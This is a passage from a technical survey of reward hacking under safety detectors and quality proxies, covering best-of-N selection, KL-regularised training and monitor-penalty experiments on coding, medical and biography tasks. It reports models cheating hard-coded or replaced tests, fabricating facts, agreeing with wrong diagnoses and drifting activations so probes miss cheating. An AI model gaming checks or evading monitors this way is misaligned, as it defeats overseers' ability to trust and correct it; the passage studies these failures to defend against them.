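The last two columns split the 256-draw figure by cause. More draws make it more likely that at least one safe response is accepted, so the fourth column is small for both reward models. The responses, detector and harm labels were identical for both, so the difference between them comes entirely from ranking. Among accepted responses, Beaver's scores had a heavier upper tail for harmful responses, while Skywork's had a heavier upper tail for safe ones.

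Beaver is the reward model from Safe RLHF. It was trained on helpfulness labels collected separately from harmlessness labels, and these can favour a detailed harmful answer over a refusal. The safety detector is then the only safeguard against harmful answers. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, and its preference data probably penalised harmful answers in addition to the detector's penalty.

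The rise under Beaver is modest, and the HarmBench classifier also makes errors. Replacing Llama Guard with Google's ShieldGemma gave the same pattern but a smaller rise, from 12.1% to 14.8%. Still, the experiment shows that how safe a detector is in use can depend on the quality proxy it is paired with.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, using robots. A simulator predicted the result of each candidate movement and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator and sorted the resulting unsafe choices into two kinds. In an *accepted unsafe choice*, the simulator predicts the violation, but progress outweighs the penalty. A larger λ would prevent this. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the simulator predicts no violation.

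To isolate unsafe choices that the predictions missed, Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement with a predicted violation, which is equivalent to an unlimited penalty. They applied this rule to the same saved decisions with different numbers of candidate movements, using a simulator that misjudged object positions. The number of missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With 5 candidates, another 268 decisions had no movement that looked safe and were not counted, so some of the rise may come from those harder decisions entering the count as candidates were added.

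On average across all 60 tasks, increasing the search from 1 candidate to 75 cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed simulators and to 4.5% with a perfect one. The simulators' errors prevented most of the possible reduction and, in some tasks, caused violations to rise with more search. When the robot had to place a banana, for example, the share of runs with a violation rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks after seeing the results.

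### From selection to training

Best-of-N selection and KL-regularised training both shift probability towards responses with high scores. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that the two give nearly the same distribution for long responses, in the sense that the KL divergence between them, divided by length, shrinks to zero. The proof requires that each step of the text depends only on a fixed length of recent text, that the reward is a sum over neighbouring steps, and that the number of samples, N, grows exponentially with length. Real reward models score whole responses, so the result applies to them only by analogy. In experiments without a safety detector, Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with the exponential weighting of KL-regularised training and found that true reward followed the same scaling law.

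The dependence on tails carries over too. If scores within a group are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the group's share by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

The spread term scales with 1/β², so it dominates when β is small. With the numbers from Wachi and colleagues' simulation, missed harm makes up 2.2% of accepted output at β = 1, 5% at β = 0.5 and 99.5% at β = 0.2. Testing only the first two values would give a designer little warning of the jump at the third.

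Training can also amplify rarer harms. In the three-group example with an unlimited penalty, missed harm makes up half of the output at β = 0.67. If it starts out a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, selection requires about a hundred times as many draws to produce the same risk, while in training, lowering β to 0.33 is enough. Many training runs use β values well below 0.33.

That comparison assumes that training finds the best policy for its objective, which a real run may not do. Policy-gradient methods can reinforce only responses they sample, and a harm with a starting probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear in a run of 100,000 responses. But unlike selection from a fixed model, training changes the model, so it can move towards such a harm in stages and generalise from one rewarded response to many similar ones. Wachi and colleagues exclude methods that use earlier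 scores to steer later responses. They suspect that such methods amplify a detector's errors more strongly, but have not shown it.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two chat models on the scores of Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. To measure missed harm directly, they used another judge, Qwen3Guard, to check for harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed.

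In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B, these misses fell from 1.48% of responses to harmful prompts to 0.54%. They fell in all 11 runs of this type, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Their share of the remaining harm mostly rose, because the harm that Jev could detect fell even faster during training. But when Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's score to 0 or 1, the misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Rounding removes the small penalty that a graded score gives a harmful response that looks only slightly suspicious.

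These results don't contradict the three-group example. The reward on harmful prompts had no quality term, so harmful answers had no 3-point advantage to amplify. The counts are also uncertain. People checked 200 responses from two other runs. Of those that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial, they judged only 13% harmful.

### Four ways to meet the limit and fail

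A policy can satisfy its measured constraint and still be a bad result in at least four ways.

| Failure | Measured cost | Quality score | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed quality proxy within a sound constraint | Low | High | Harmless but poor work |
| Missed harm | Low | Ordinary | Some harm, about as common as in the starting model |
| Both errors aligned | Low | High | Harm that grows with optimisation |
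| Useless safe output | Low | Low, if the proxy is sound | Refusals and empty answers |

A sound safety constraint does not correct flaws in the quality proxy that fall outside the constraint. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. Singha trained agents on a grid containing squares that gave a reward but did not serve the real goal. In the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited these squares 4,290 times, and an agent trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for keeping penalties within a limit, visited them 4,301 times.

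Missed harm is mildest when it has no quality advantage. It stays near its starting level, so measuring it before training gives a fair idea of how much will remain. When the two errors are aligned, that measurement is a poor guide because the harm grows with every increase in optimisation pressure, as in the Beaver experiment.

Putting too much weight on safety can make a model's output safe but useless. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training on Jev's scores cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 24% to about 5%. But refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. On ordinary instructions, the trained models won only 17% and 20% of comparisons with their starting model. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts raised these win rates to 44% and 47%. With Llama, models trained with the added score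 won 59% and 53% of comparisons with their starting model, and attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

Singha's own method, which discounts uncertain rewards, may have a similar problem. It reduced visits to the false rewards to 274, but the agent's average reward was only 1.23. The real goal gave a reward of 10, so the agent seems to have rarely reached it.

### A cost aimed at the right behaviour

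A cost can also repair a flawed reward if it covers exactly the behaviour that the reward gets wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example in which a robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The quality proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty. The true reward counts the pieces of dirt delivered to the bin. The robot can raise the sensor's count by delivering dirt, but also by covering it with a rug or picking it up and never delivering it.

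An agent trained only on the sensor covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then charged a cost of 1 for each covered piece and for any piece the robot still held at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view is delivered, covered or still in hand, so

$$\text{rise in sensor count} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

Subtracting the cost once would therefore turn the proxy into the true reward. Osei used λ = 2, so each covered piece earned 1 − 2 = −1 and each delivered piece earned 1. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

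| Agent | Rise in sensor count | True reward | Cost | Pieces covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With penalty | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Osei describes the second agent as free of abandoned dirt, but its remaining cost of 1 means that it ended the episode still holding a piece of dirt. Demonstrations of honest cleaning also contributed to the result. They made up half of each training batch, because random exploration rarely finds the whole sequence of picking up, carrying and depositing. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the agent trained on the sensor alone. The published results cover a single layout.

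The equation also guarantees that if training enforces a hard cap of K on the cost in every episode, the true reward can never be more than K below the rise in the sensor count. This guarantee holds because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor and could detect each one perfectly. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the sensor count would rise with no cost and no true reward. The equation would no longer hold, and the penalty on covering would give the robot an incentive to use the cupboard.

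### Limiting drift

In the three-group example with an unlimited penalty, the odds of missed harm against safe output are

$$\frac{m}{s}\,e^{g/\beta}$$

where m and s are the starting shares of missed harm and safe responses, and g is the quality advantage of missed harm. Each remedy changes one part of this formula. A better detector reduces m, a better quality proxy reduces g, and a limit on drift keeps β high.

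| Change | Missed harm, β = 1 | Missed harm, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| Double β | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Make missed harm ten times rarer | 2.2% | 31.0% |
| Reduce the quality advantage from 3 to 1 | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Remove the quality advantage | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Raising β is the easiest change, since it needs no new labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations still limited drift with a KL penalty as of 2026. But a higher β also holds back improvements. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses were both safe and excellent, and scored 3 points above the ordinary safe ones, as the missed harms do. Training would increase the share of both groups by the same factor. Each would make up 15.6% of the output at β = 1, but only 2.9% at β = 3.

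Limits on drift also can't bring harm below its starting level. Wachi and colleagues prove this kind of bound for any method that stays close to the starting model's accepted responses. If a share κ of those are harmful, and the policy's chi-squared divergence from them (another measure of distance) is D, then

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{D\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

The bound holds for any number of draws, but it is loose: with κ = 1.1% and D = 1, it allows a rate of 11.5%. The paper's method, which samples from the accepted responses with a penalty on this divergence, kept harm closer to the starting level than plain best-of-N did when Beaver was used for ranking. With Skywork, it returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N, because it relied less on Skywork's ranking, which favoured safety.

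A KL penalty can fail altogether if the reward model makes extreme errors too often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy could then give a response with an enormous false score t about once in every t responses. This would raise its average score by about a point, while adding a KL divergence that shrinks towards zero as t grows. The same method can raise the average by any amount without improving true quality.

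The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. When the researchers searched directly for high-scoring text, using the best example 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the score by about 0.02 points. They show that a KL penalty permits good results if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They doubt that real errors are independent, and errors that favour missed harm are not independent of quality. Bounding the reward rules out the extreme case, but in the three-group example an advantage of only 3 points was enough to undermine the safety constraint.

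Other limits on drift may work better than the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the penalty with periodic resets of the reference model and with gradient regularisation, which discourages steep gradients during training. Gradient regularisation did best in most cases, though resets were slightly ahead with the strongest reward model. These tests measured overall quality and accuracy but not missed harm.

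For selection, the equivalent of weaker optimisation is to choose randomly among the high-scoring candidates, favouring those with higher scores. Khattar and colleagues found that this cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly. It helped less when there were errors in object positions. They also tried refitting the relative weights of safety and progress. For the position errors, the best fit gave safety a weight of zero, and violations rose slightly.

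### Better detectors and better quality proxies

A detector that misses a tenth as much harm reduces the odds of missed harm by a factor of ten at any β. This nearly fixes the problem when optimisation is weak, but at β = 0.5 it still leaves 31% of the output harmful, and at β = 0.25 it would leave 99%.

Adding a second detector may also help less than its accuracy suggests. Lee and colleagues found that Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 expected if the two detectors' errors were independent, and WildGuard missed 16. The human check also found ten harmful responses from the trained policies that Jev had confidently passed. Two of the strongest commercial models, acting as judges, caught only one of these ten. Human annotators often disagreed about such responses too, so part of the difficulty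 is deciding what counts as harmful.

*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports that training a model to avoid a safety filter often pushes its responses close to the filter's cut-off, where missed harms and false alarms are most common. It proposes rewarding responses whose safety scores are far from the cut-off on either side. Clearly harmful responses also earn this reward, but the filter will catch them. The method therefore suits systems that keep the filter after training, though it would make a model released without the filter less safe.

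Improving the quality proxy helps most when optimisation is strong, because the quality advantage g is in the exponent. Cutting g from 3 to 1 helps less than the better detector at β = 1 but far more at β = 0.5. If the proxy scores harmful responses that the detector misses even slightly below safe ones, optimisation starts to remove them, which is probably what happened with Skywork. A designer could therefore penalise harm in the quality labels too, and keep the separate cost to enforce the limit. This would make the quality measure less pure and may increase refusals.

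Another option is a more cautious proxy, such as the reward model in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which is trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. An ordinary reward model needed a KL penalty to prevent reward hacking, but the pessimistic one did not. However, this only corrects overrated quality, so a harmful answer that really is detailed and useful to the person asking would keep its high score.

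Both models need labelled examples of the errors that training will exploit, but the starting model's ordinary outputs seldom include them. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect in a simple case where a judge overrates some rare kinds of bad response, and labelling a response of one kind corrects the judge's rating of that kind. Suppose there are 100 kinds, which together make up 0.1% of the starting model's output. Even with 70,000 labels on ordinary outputs, there is a 95% chance that more than a tenth of the trained policy's output will be bad.

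Dandapanthula and colleagues propose instead labelling responses from a model already optimised against the flawed judge, with extra weight on its less likely ones. In the same example, about 1,540 labels are enough to correct every error with 95% probability, and this number doesn't grow as the bad responses become rarer. The guarantee assumes that the judge is close to the truth in a specific sense that designers usually can't verify. On clinical notes and a test of flattery, they found that such labels reduced reward hacking where labels on the starting model's outputs did not. They tested the method on quality, but a safety team could look for missed harm the same way, by training a trial policy against the current detector and having people label the policy's outputs.

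## What training runs with detector penalties have found

Jiang and colleagues used their detector as a training penalty, which removed nearly all the cheating when its weight was large enough. A month later, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, reported that the model kept cheating in most of their runs under a similar penalty. Both teams trained small Qwen3 models with GRPO on programming problems and kept the penalty weight fixed throughout each run.

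### Cheating with and without a penalty

In Jiang and colleagues' training runs, the model could not edit the tests. Cheating meant writing the expected outputs into the program or treating the visible inputs as special cases. The prompt openly allowed this, because an earlier prompt that did not mention it had produced no cheating in 160 attempts.

Each of the 120 training steps used eight attempts at one problem. Every 20 steps, the policy tried 60 held-out problems, and GPT-5.4 judged the solutions that passed. Some runs also trained on problems whose visible tests contained a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass those tests. The table averages the evaluations from step 20 to step 120, and its ranges cover two versions of the detector.

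| Training problems | λ | Cheating share of passes, no penalty | Cheating share, with penalty | Honest passes per attempt, no penalty | Honest passes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 10 | 85% | 1.5–4.7% | 8% | 29–31% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 85% | 2.4–3.0% | 8% | 29–32% |
| Correct tests, very weak KL penalty | 10 | 91% | 2.8% | 5% | 27% |
| Some wrong tests | 10 | 82% | 1.4–2.7% | 8% | 27–30% |
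| Some wrong tests | 1 | 82% | 30% | 8% | 23% |
| Some wrong tests | 0.5 | 82% | 81% | 8% | 10% |

Some of these figures differ in the paper's appendix (for example, 93% instead of 85% for the unpenalised runs), but the pattern is the same. A program that passes honestly can still be incorrect. With a penalty of 2 or more, 16 to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty.

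The break-even formula shows why the weak penalties had so little effect. At λ = 1, the detector gave cheating passes an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05. Cheating therefore earned 0.11 and failing earned −0.05, so cheating was still the best option on a problem with a wrong test. With these scores, λ has to exceed about 1.2 for failing to earn more than cheating. Jiang and colleagues tried the weak penalties only in runs that included wrong tests, so a smaller λ might be enough when every problem has an honest solution.

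More training reduced cheating at λ = 1. The cheating share had fallen to 7% by step 120, and in six runs that continued to step 360 it was zero over the last hundred steps. On problems with correct tests, an honest pass earned 0.99 and a cheating pass 0.11, and the policy may have applied what it learned there to the problems with wrong tests. At λ = 0.5, more training increased cheating, and five continued runs had an average cheating share of 95%.

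### Small false alarms under a large penalty

Jiang and colleagues also trained against an alternative detector. They showed the model its finished work, asked whether it had responded truthfully, filled in the answer "Yes", and read the activations at that answer. At λ = 10, this honesty-question detector did about as well as their own detector for the first 120 steps. They then continued ten pairs of runs to step 360.

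| Step | Honest passes, main detector | Honest passes, honesty question | Empty solutions, main detector | Empty solutions, honesty question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24% | 19% | 26% | 41% |
| 240 | 27% | 7% | 17% | 74% |
| 360 | 22% | 2% | 21% | 90% |

At step 360, neither group of policies passed any tests by cheating, but training with one of the two detectors had taught the model to submit nothing. The cheating rate alone would therefore not have distinguished the detectors.

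The likely cause is the detector's scores for honest work. Late in the first 120 steps, the honesty-question detector gave only 2.9% of honest passing solutions a score of 0.5 or more, an apparently acceptable false positive rate. However, the penalty was λ times the raw score, with no cut-off. Honest passes scored about 0.2 on average, so at λ = 10 they lost about 2 points, twice the reward for passing. With the main detector, they lost only 0.05 points because their scores were so close to zero. A designer who plans to multiply a raw score by a large λ should therefore check the average score on good responses as well as the false positive rate.

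Two changes increased honest passes. Penalizing only the part of the score above 0.5 raised them from 6% to 17% over the last hundred steps, although 5% of passes were then cheating. Retraining the honesty-question detector on better labels worked best, with 26% honest passes and 0.5% of passes cheating. The newer version of the main detector, trained on the same labels, had 20% and 0.8%, but the difference in honest passes between the two detectors was within the noise.

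A smaller experiment tested an honesty-question penalty with λ = 10 on another model, Qwen3.5-4B, using simpler problems. The model cheated in seven of ten runs without the penalty and in two of ten with it. It ended up solving no problems in two of the unpenalised runs and one of the penalised runs.

### A text-only detector that lost its accuracy

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple classifier based on the words and two-word phrases in the finished files. It detected cheating well on ordinary data, with an average AUC of 0.967 on problems with read-only tests. As a penalty at λ = 10, it worked for a while. Between steps 21 and 120, 5.6% of passing solutions in training involved cheating, compared with 2.2% under the main detector.

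In eight runs that continued to step 240, the cheating share rose to 46%. The classifier's AUC on the policy's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually scored honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones. The classifier gave 339 of 344 cheating solutions a score below 0.5. The main detector, which was not used in these runs, flagged 96% of the same solutions. Most of the cheating came from a few runs, so the average could be quite different with other random seeds.

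The word classifier's reliance on text alone does not fully explain its failure. Another text-only detector, using 22 hand-chosen features of the files, had almost the same AUC before training (0.973). Its AUC was still 0.98 between steps 121 and 240, and only 1.2% of passes on unseen problems were cheating. A designer could not have told from the two initial AUCs which detector to use.

### Labelling attempts or successes

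The better labels that fixed the honesty-question detector came from a second round of judging. The first round had skipped very short solutions and most attempts that failed the visible tests without editing those tests, and had counted them all as honest. In the second round, Jiang and colleagues found another 8,413 shortcuts, about 5% of the dataset. Many were failed attempts to cheat.

Detectors trained only on successful cheating did badly at recognising attempts when the model could edit the tests. This may have been because most successful cheating came from the version with read-only tests, which left few examples of test editing to train on. To rule this out, the researchers trained detectors on editable tests alone, with 294 positive examples from the same problems under each kind of label. The activation detector had an AUC of 0.94 with attempt labels and 0.44 with success labels.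 The honesty-question detector had an AUC of 0.99 with attempt labels and 0.18 with success labels.

The detectors trained on successes could still distinguish successful shortcuts from honest passes, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.93. Among failures, however, they scored attempts to cheat no higher than honest work. Used as a training penalty, such a detector would not penalize failed attempts to cheat and might penalize honest failures more. The problem was much smaller with read-only tests, where the best activation detectors had AUCs of about 0.99 with either kind of label.

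### Accurate before training, unreliable during it

Wong and colleagues wanted cheating to appear without encouragement. Their coding task gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard LeetCode problems and named the function that would run the tests. If the model's answer defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. The reward was 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, and each run had 400 steps of 256 responses. A run counted as cheating if successful cheats outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model had stopped giving useful answers.

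The training runs used two kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and was trained on examples of deception from other settings. The other was a judge model, Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of reward hacking but no description of this loophole. Each flagged response lost 3 points, but the model still cheated in most runs. Compared with before training, final performance on the real tests was slightly better with the judge and slightly worse with the probe.

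To separate the effect of accuracy from that of other qualities, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that returned the true answer except for random errors, which leave the policy no pattern to learn. Those with 90% or 70% accuracy did as well as the real detectors or better, including some that had been more accurate before training.

They explain the result for 90% accuracy with a calculation. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and loses 3 points nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more about 35% of the time, for an average of 1.55. If it loses 3 points to a false alarm one time in ten, its average falls to 1.25, which is still more than cheating earns. The table extends this calculation to the other detectors, using their recall and false positive rate before training.

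| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Reward for cheating | Reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

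Cheating earned much more reward than honest work from the start when the probe was the detector, and about the same reward when the Qwen judge was. A penalty of 3 would therefore have been too small for either detector even if neither had lost accuracy during training.

The judges did lose accuracy, some more than others. GLM 5.1 started with almost the same error rates as the Qwen judge, but its accuracy fell less. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against the Qwen judge solved 12.7%. In general, more capable judges lost less accuracy, though Wong and colleagues tested only four. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen but hurt GLM.

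The judges also shared weaknesses. In three runs trained against the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in those runs fell by between 30% and 34%.

Wong and colleagues could separate two causes of the probe's lost accuracy by scoring each response twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from the starting model's. If both scores are low, the probe would have missed that response even before training. If only the trained model's score is low, training has changed the activations. The first kind of miss came earlier, and the second appeared once cheating was common. By then, the change in activations had lowered the average score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the change was in the layer that the probe read, with some in a nearby layer.

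### How strong should the penalty be?

Wong and colleagues set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing, and moved the detector's cut-off to flag more or fewer responses. They also compared a fixed penalty for each flagged response with one that rises with the detector's score.

Stronger penalties led to less cheating, while the weakest had no effect. But stronger penalties were also weakly associated with larger changes in the activations that the probe reads (a correlation of −0.24, compared with −0.65 between penalty strength and cheating).

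At the strongest setting, where the graded penalty could reach twice the reward for passing, 40% of the runs collapsed. The average penalty was then nearly as large as the reward for a correct solution, and almost all the flagged responses were false alarms. A useless answer that escaped the penalty scored higher than a serious attempt that failed and was flagged, so training reinforced useless answers. This probably also explains the empty solutions that policies submitted in Jiang and colleagues' longer runs. Collapse was rare overall, affecting 12 of the 670 runs that Wong and colleagues trained for the paper.

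The probe's cut-off was hard to set in advance. A cut-off that gave a 10% false positive rate on the deception data gave about 40% on the coding task. One meant to give a 1% rate kept false positives below 1%, but recall was only 13%.

In one run, the probe got worse at detecting cheating even though the run looked like a complete success. With a low cut-off, the probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them false alarms. By the end it flagged almost nothing, and the model had never taken up cheating. When the researchers tested the probe on a fixed set of known cheating responses, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. In learning to avoid false alarms, the model had also made real cheating harder to detect, so a later round of training could start with detection already weakened.

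### Dropping flagged responses

A designer can also leave flagged responses out of the policy update, which Wong and colleagues call screening. The difference from a penalty is easiest to see in the earlier group of eight attempts, where three passed by tampering, one passed honestly and four failed honestly. Suppose the detector now catches only two of the three cheats. The group-relative scores are:

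| Attempt | Number | Penalty, λ = 2 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, caught | 2 | −1.4 | Left out |
| Cheating, missed | 1 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Honest pass | 1 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Honest failure | 4 | 0 | −0.7 |

Both methods reinforce the missed cheat as much as the honest pass. The penalty also makes the two caught cheats less likely, which should discourage similar behaviour. Screening does not, so it depends more on high recall. But screening never lowers the policy's score for setting off the detector, which probably explains why the probe's readings did not drift in the screening runs. In some of those runs, the policy still learned to cheat in ways the probe had never detected. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

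Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every true case of cheating, four of ten runs still learned to cheat. Their labels counted a response as cheating only if it successfully replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. A correct solution that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, so training kept reinforcing test replacement. Here too, the labels should have covered attempts to cheat as well as successful cheating.

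### Easier problems

The standard set of coding problems was hard for the model, which had an average success rate of 20% before training. Wong and colleagues made two easier sets of the same size, with success rates of 38% and 49%. Without a detector, the model cheated in all ten runs on the standard set and in six of ten on the easiest set, where cheating began about 70 steps later. With detectors, the model also cheated less on easier problems.

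This is what the break-even formula predicts, since a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from cheating. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps hardly changed the results, so easier problems probably didn't just delay cheating until after the runs ended. However, a developer usually wants the model to learn from hard problems, so mixing easy and hard problems or gradually increasing the difficulty may be more practical.

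### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They lowered the cut-offs to raise recall, added easier problems, switched to a more capable judge, and screened with the probe.

In the medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, which counts as cheating. The original probe had no effect on cheating, and the original judge reduced it somewhat. With the changes, cheating fell by 22 points with the probe and 23 with the judge, back to the level of models trained without the loophole. Performance fell by about 1 point with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

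The improved probe was a poor detector by the usual measures, with an AUC of 0.65, a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 48%, so it threw out nearly half the acceptable responses. It succeeded because a false alarm in screening only removes one training example, whereas under a penalty it teaches the model to avoid a good answer. However, the researchers chose the new cut-off using labelled responses from the medical task itself, which a designer may not have.

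In the other task, the model writes a one-paragraph biography and earns reward for accuracy, detail and quality, with detail counting double. The model learned to invent facts. It cheated as much with both original detectors as with none. The improved judge cut the share of cheating responses by 86 percentage points and almost eliminated the behaviour, while the improved probe cut it by only 9 points. That probe had a recall of 68% on its test data but caught only about 30% of the invented biographies that appeared during training. Easier subjects and screening made the probe's results slightly worse.

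Accuracy also recovered only partly. The average share of supported facts was 11% without a detector and 32% with the improved judge. Removing the reward's extra weight on detail improved accuracy more than using a detector did, raising the share to 49%.

### Why the penalty worked in one study and often failed in the other

The clearest difference is in the detectors' training data. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on 133,009 attempts by the same model at the same kind of problem, including 26,329 shortcuts. The probe used by Wong and colleagues was trained only on deception in other settings. When they trained a new probe on cheating from three of their own unpenalised runs, recall rose to 92%, and using the probe as a penalty suppressed cheating. Its readings still drifted by 0.32 on new random seeds, and stayed stable only when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied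 its training data.

Even within one study, detectors trained on one kind of cheating did not always work well on another. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on attempts with editable tests and evaluated them on attempts with read-only tests. The AUC of the detector used in most of their penalty runs fell from 0.997 to 0.67, although a later version of the detector reached 0.96.

Labels may also have mattered. Jiang and colleagues' detectors learned from many failed attempts to cheat, even in the first round of labelling, while Wong and colleagues' coding labels covered only successful ones, which caused the screening experiment to fail. Task difficulty also favoured Jiang and colleagues' policy. Under a strong penalty, it passed the visible tests honestly in about 30% of attempts, so each batch usually contained honest successes to reinforce. Wong and colleagues' model started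 with harder problems and had to pass every test.

Two further differences make the studies less contradictory than they look. The penalties that worked for Jiang and colleagues were 2 and 10 times the reward for passing, while the standard penalty of Wong and colleagues was equal to it. When Jiang and colleagues used a penalty equal to the reward, their policy also cheated often, at least in the first 120 steps. They also trained on far fewer attempts. Their 120-step runs, with eight attempts per step, gave the policy 960 attempts to learn from, and their longest runs gave it 2,880, while Wong and colleagues used about 102,400 responses per run. The policy of Wong and colleagues therefore had far more opportunity to find its detector's weaknesses, and the larger penalties may stop working with that much training. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two setups,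 so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

### What an adjustable multiplier would have done

Neither study adjusted λ during a run, so neither shows whether an adaptive multiplier would have settled or oscillated. But both recorded the detector scores that would have been used to update it.

Under the text-only detector, nearly half of the passing solutions involved cheating but almost none had a high score, so a multiplier λ would have fallen and reduced the penalty. The honesty-question detector would have caused the opposite problem, because it gave honest solutions an average score of about 0.2. With a limit of, say, 0.05, λ would have kept rising and pushed the policy towards empty answers even faster. With a limit of 0.3, λ could have fallen far enough for honest solutions to earn a net reward again.

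The experiments on penalty strength also suggest that overshoot in λ could be harmful, since the strongest fixed penalties caused the most collapses. But Wong and colleagues held those penalties constant for hundreds of steps, and a short spike in λ might do less damage. Neither study tested whether lowering λ as the model improves would work better than a fixed weight.

### An image detector that held up

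A third study, which gave the policy much less freedom, found little loss of accuracy. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, left the image generator unchanged. Such a generator starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. Every few steps, a small trained policy takes a summary of the unfinished image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to suppress unsafe content. The policy's reward combines lower detector scores, image quality and a match to the prompt, all with fixed weights.

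With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of unsafe images fell from 41% to 21% on ordinary harmful prompts and from 49% to 17% on prompts designed to get past filters. The detector's AUC was 0.96 on images made without the policy and 0.94 with it, and the share of unsafe images it missed rose from 4% to 6%. When Han and Lee removed the final reward, which includes the quality score, safety was nearly as good but the images were clearly worse.

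The policy's limited set of actions probably protected the detector. Unlike a language model in training, the policy could not change the generator's activations or produce new kinds of content. Deliberate attacks on the generation process were more damaging, raising the share of unsafe images the detector missed to as much as 17%. The detector was also a fast copy of two existing image checkers, and Han and Lee measured its misses against those checkers' scores, so the 6% excludes any harm that both checkers miss.

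## Checking whether a trained model meets the constraint

The safety and quality scores at the end of a training run come from the same detector and quality proxy that the model was trained to optimise. A developer therefore needs to test the model outside the run, with fresh prompts, fresh labels and a separate measure of quality. If those tests reveal a problem, the training curves can help explain it.

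### Measured cost on fresh prompts

The measured cost is the easiest thing to check, because the detector can score as many responses as the developer wants. The prompts used for the check must not have been used for training, tuning or choosing a checkpoint. For example, if a developer scores 20 checkpoints on about 800 responses each, and every checkpoint has a true flag rate of 2%, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 1.1% on average, just by chance.

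*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, from June 2025, builds a formal test into the training method. The method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set aside some prompts for the final test (4,000 in the main experiments).
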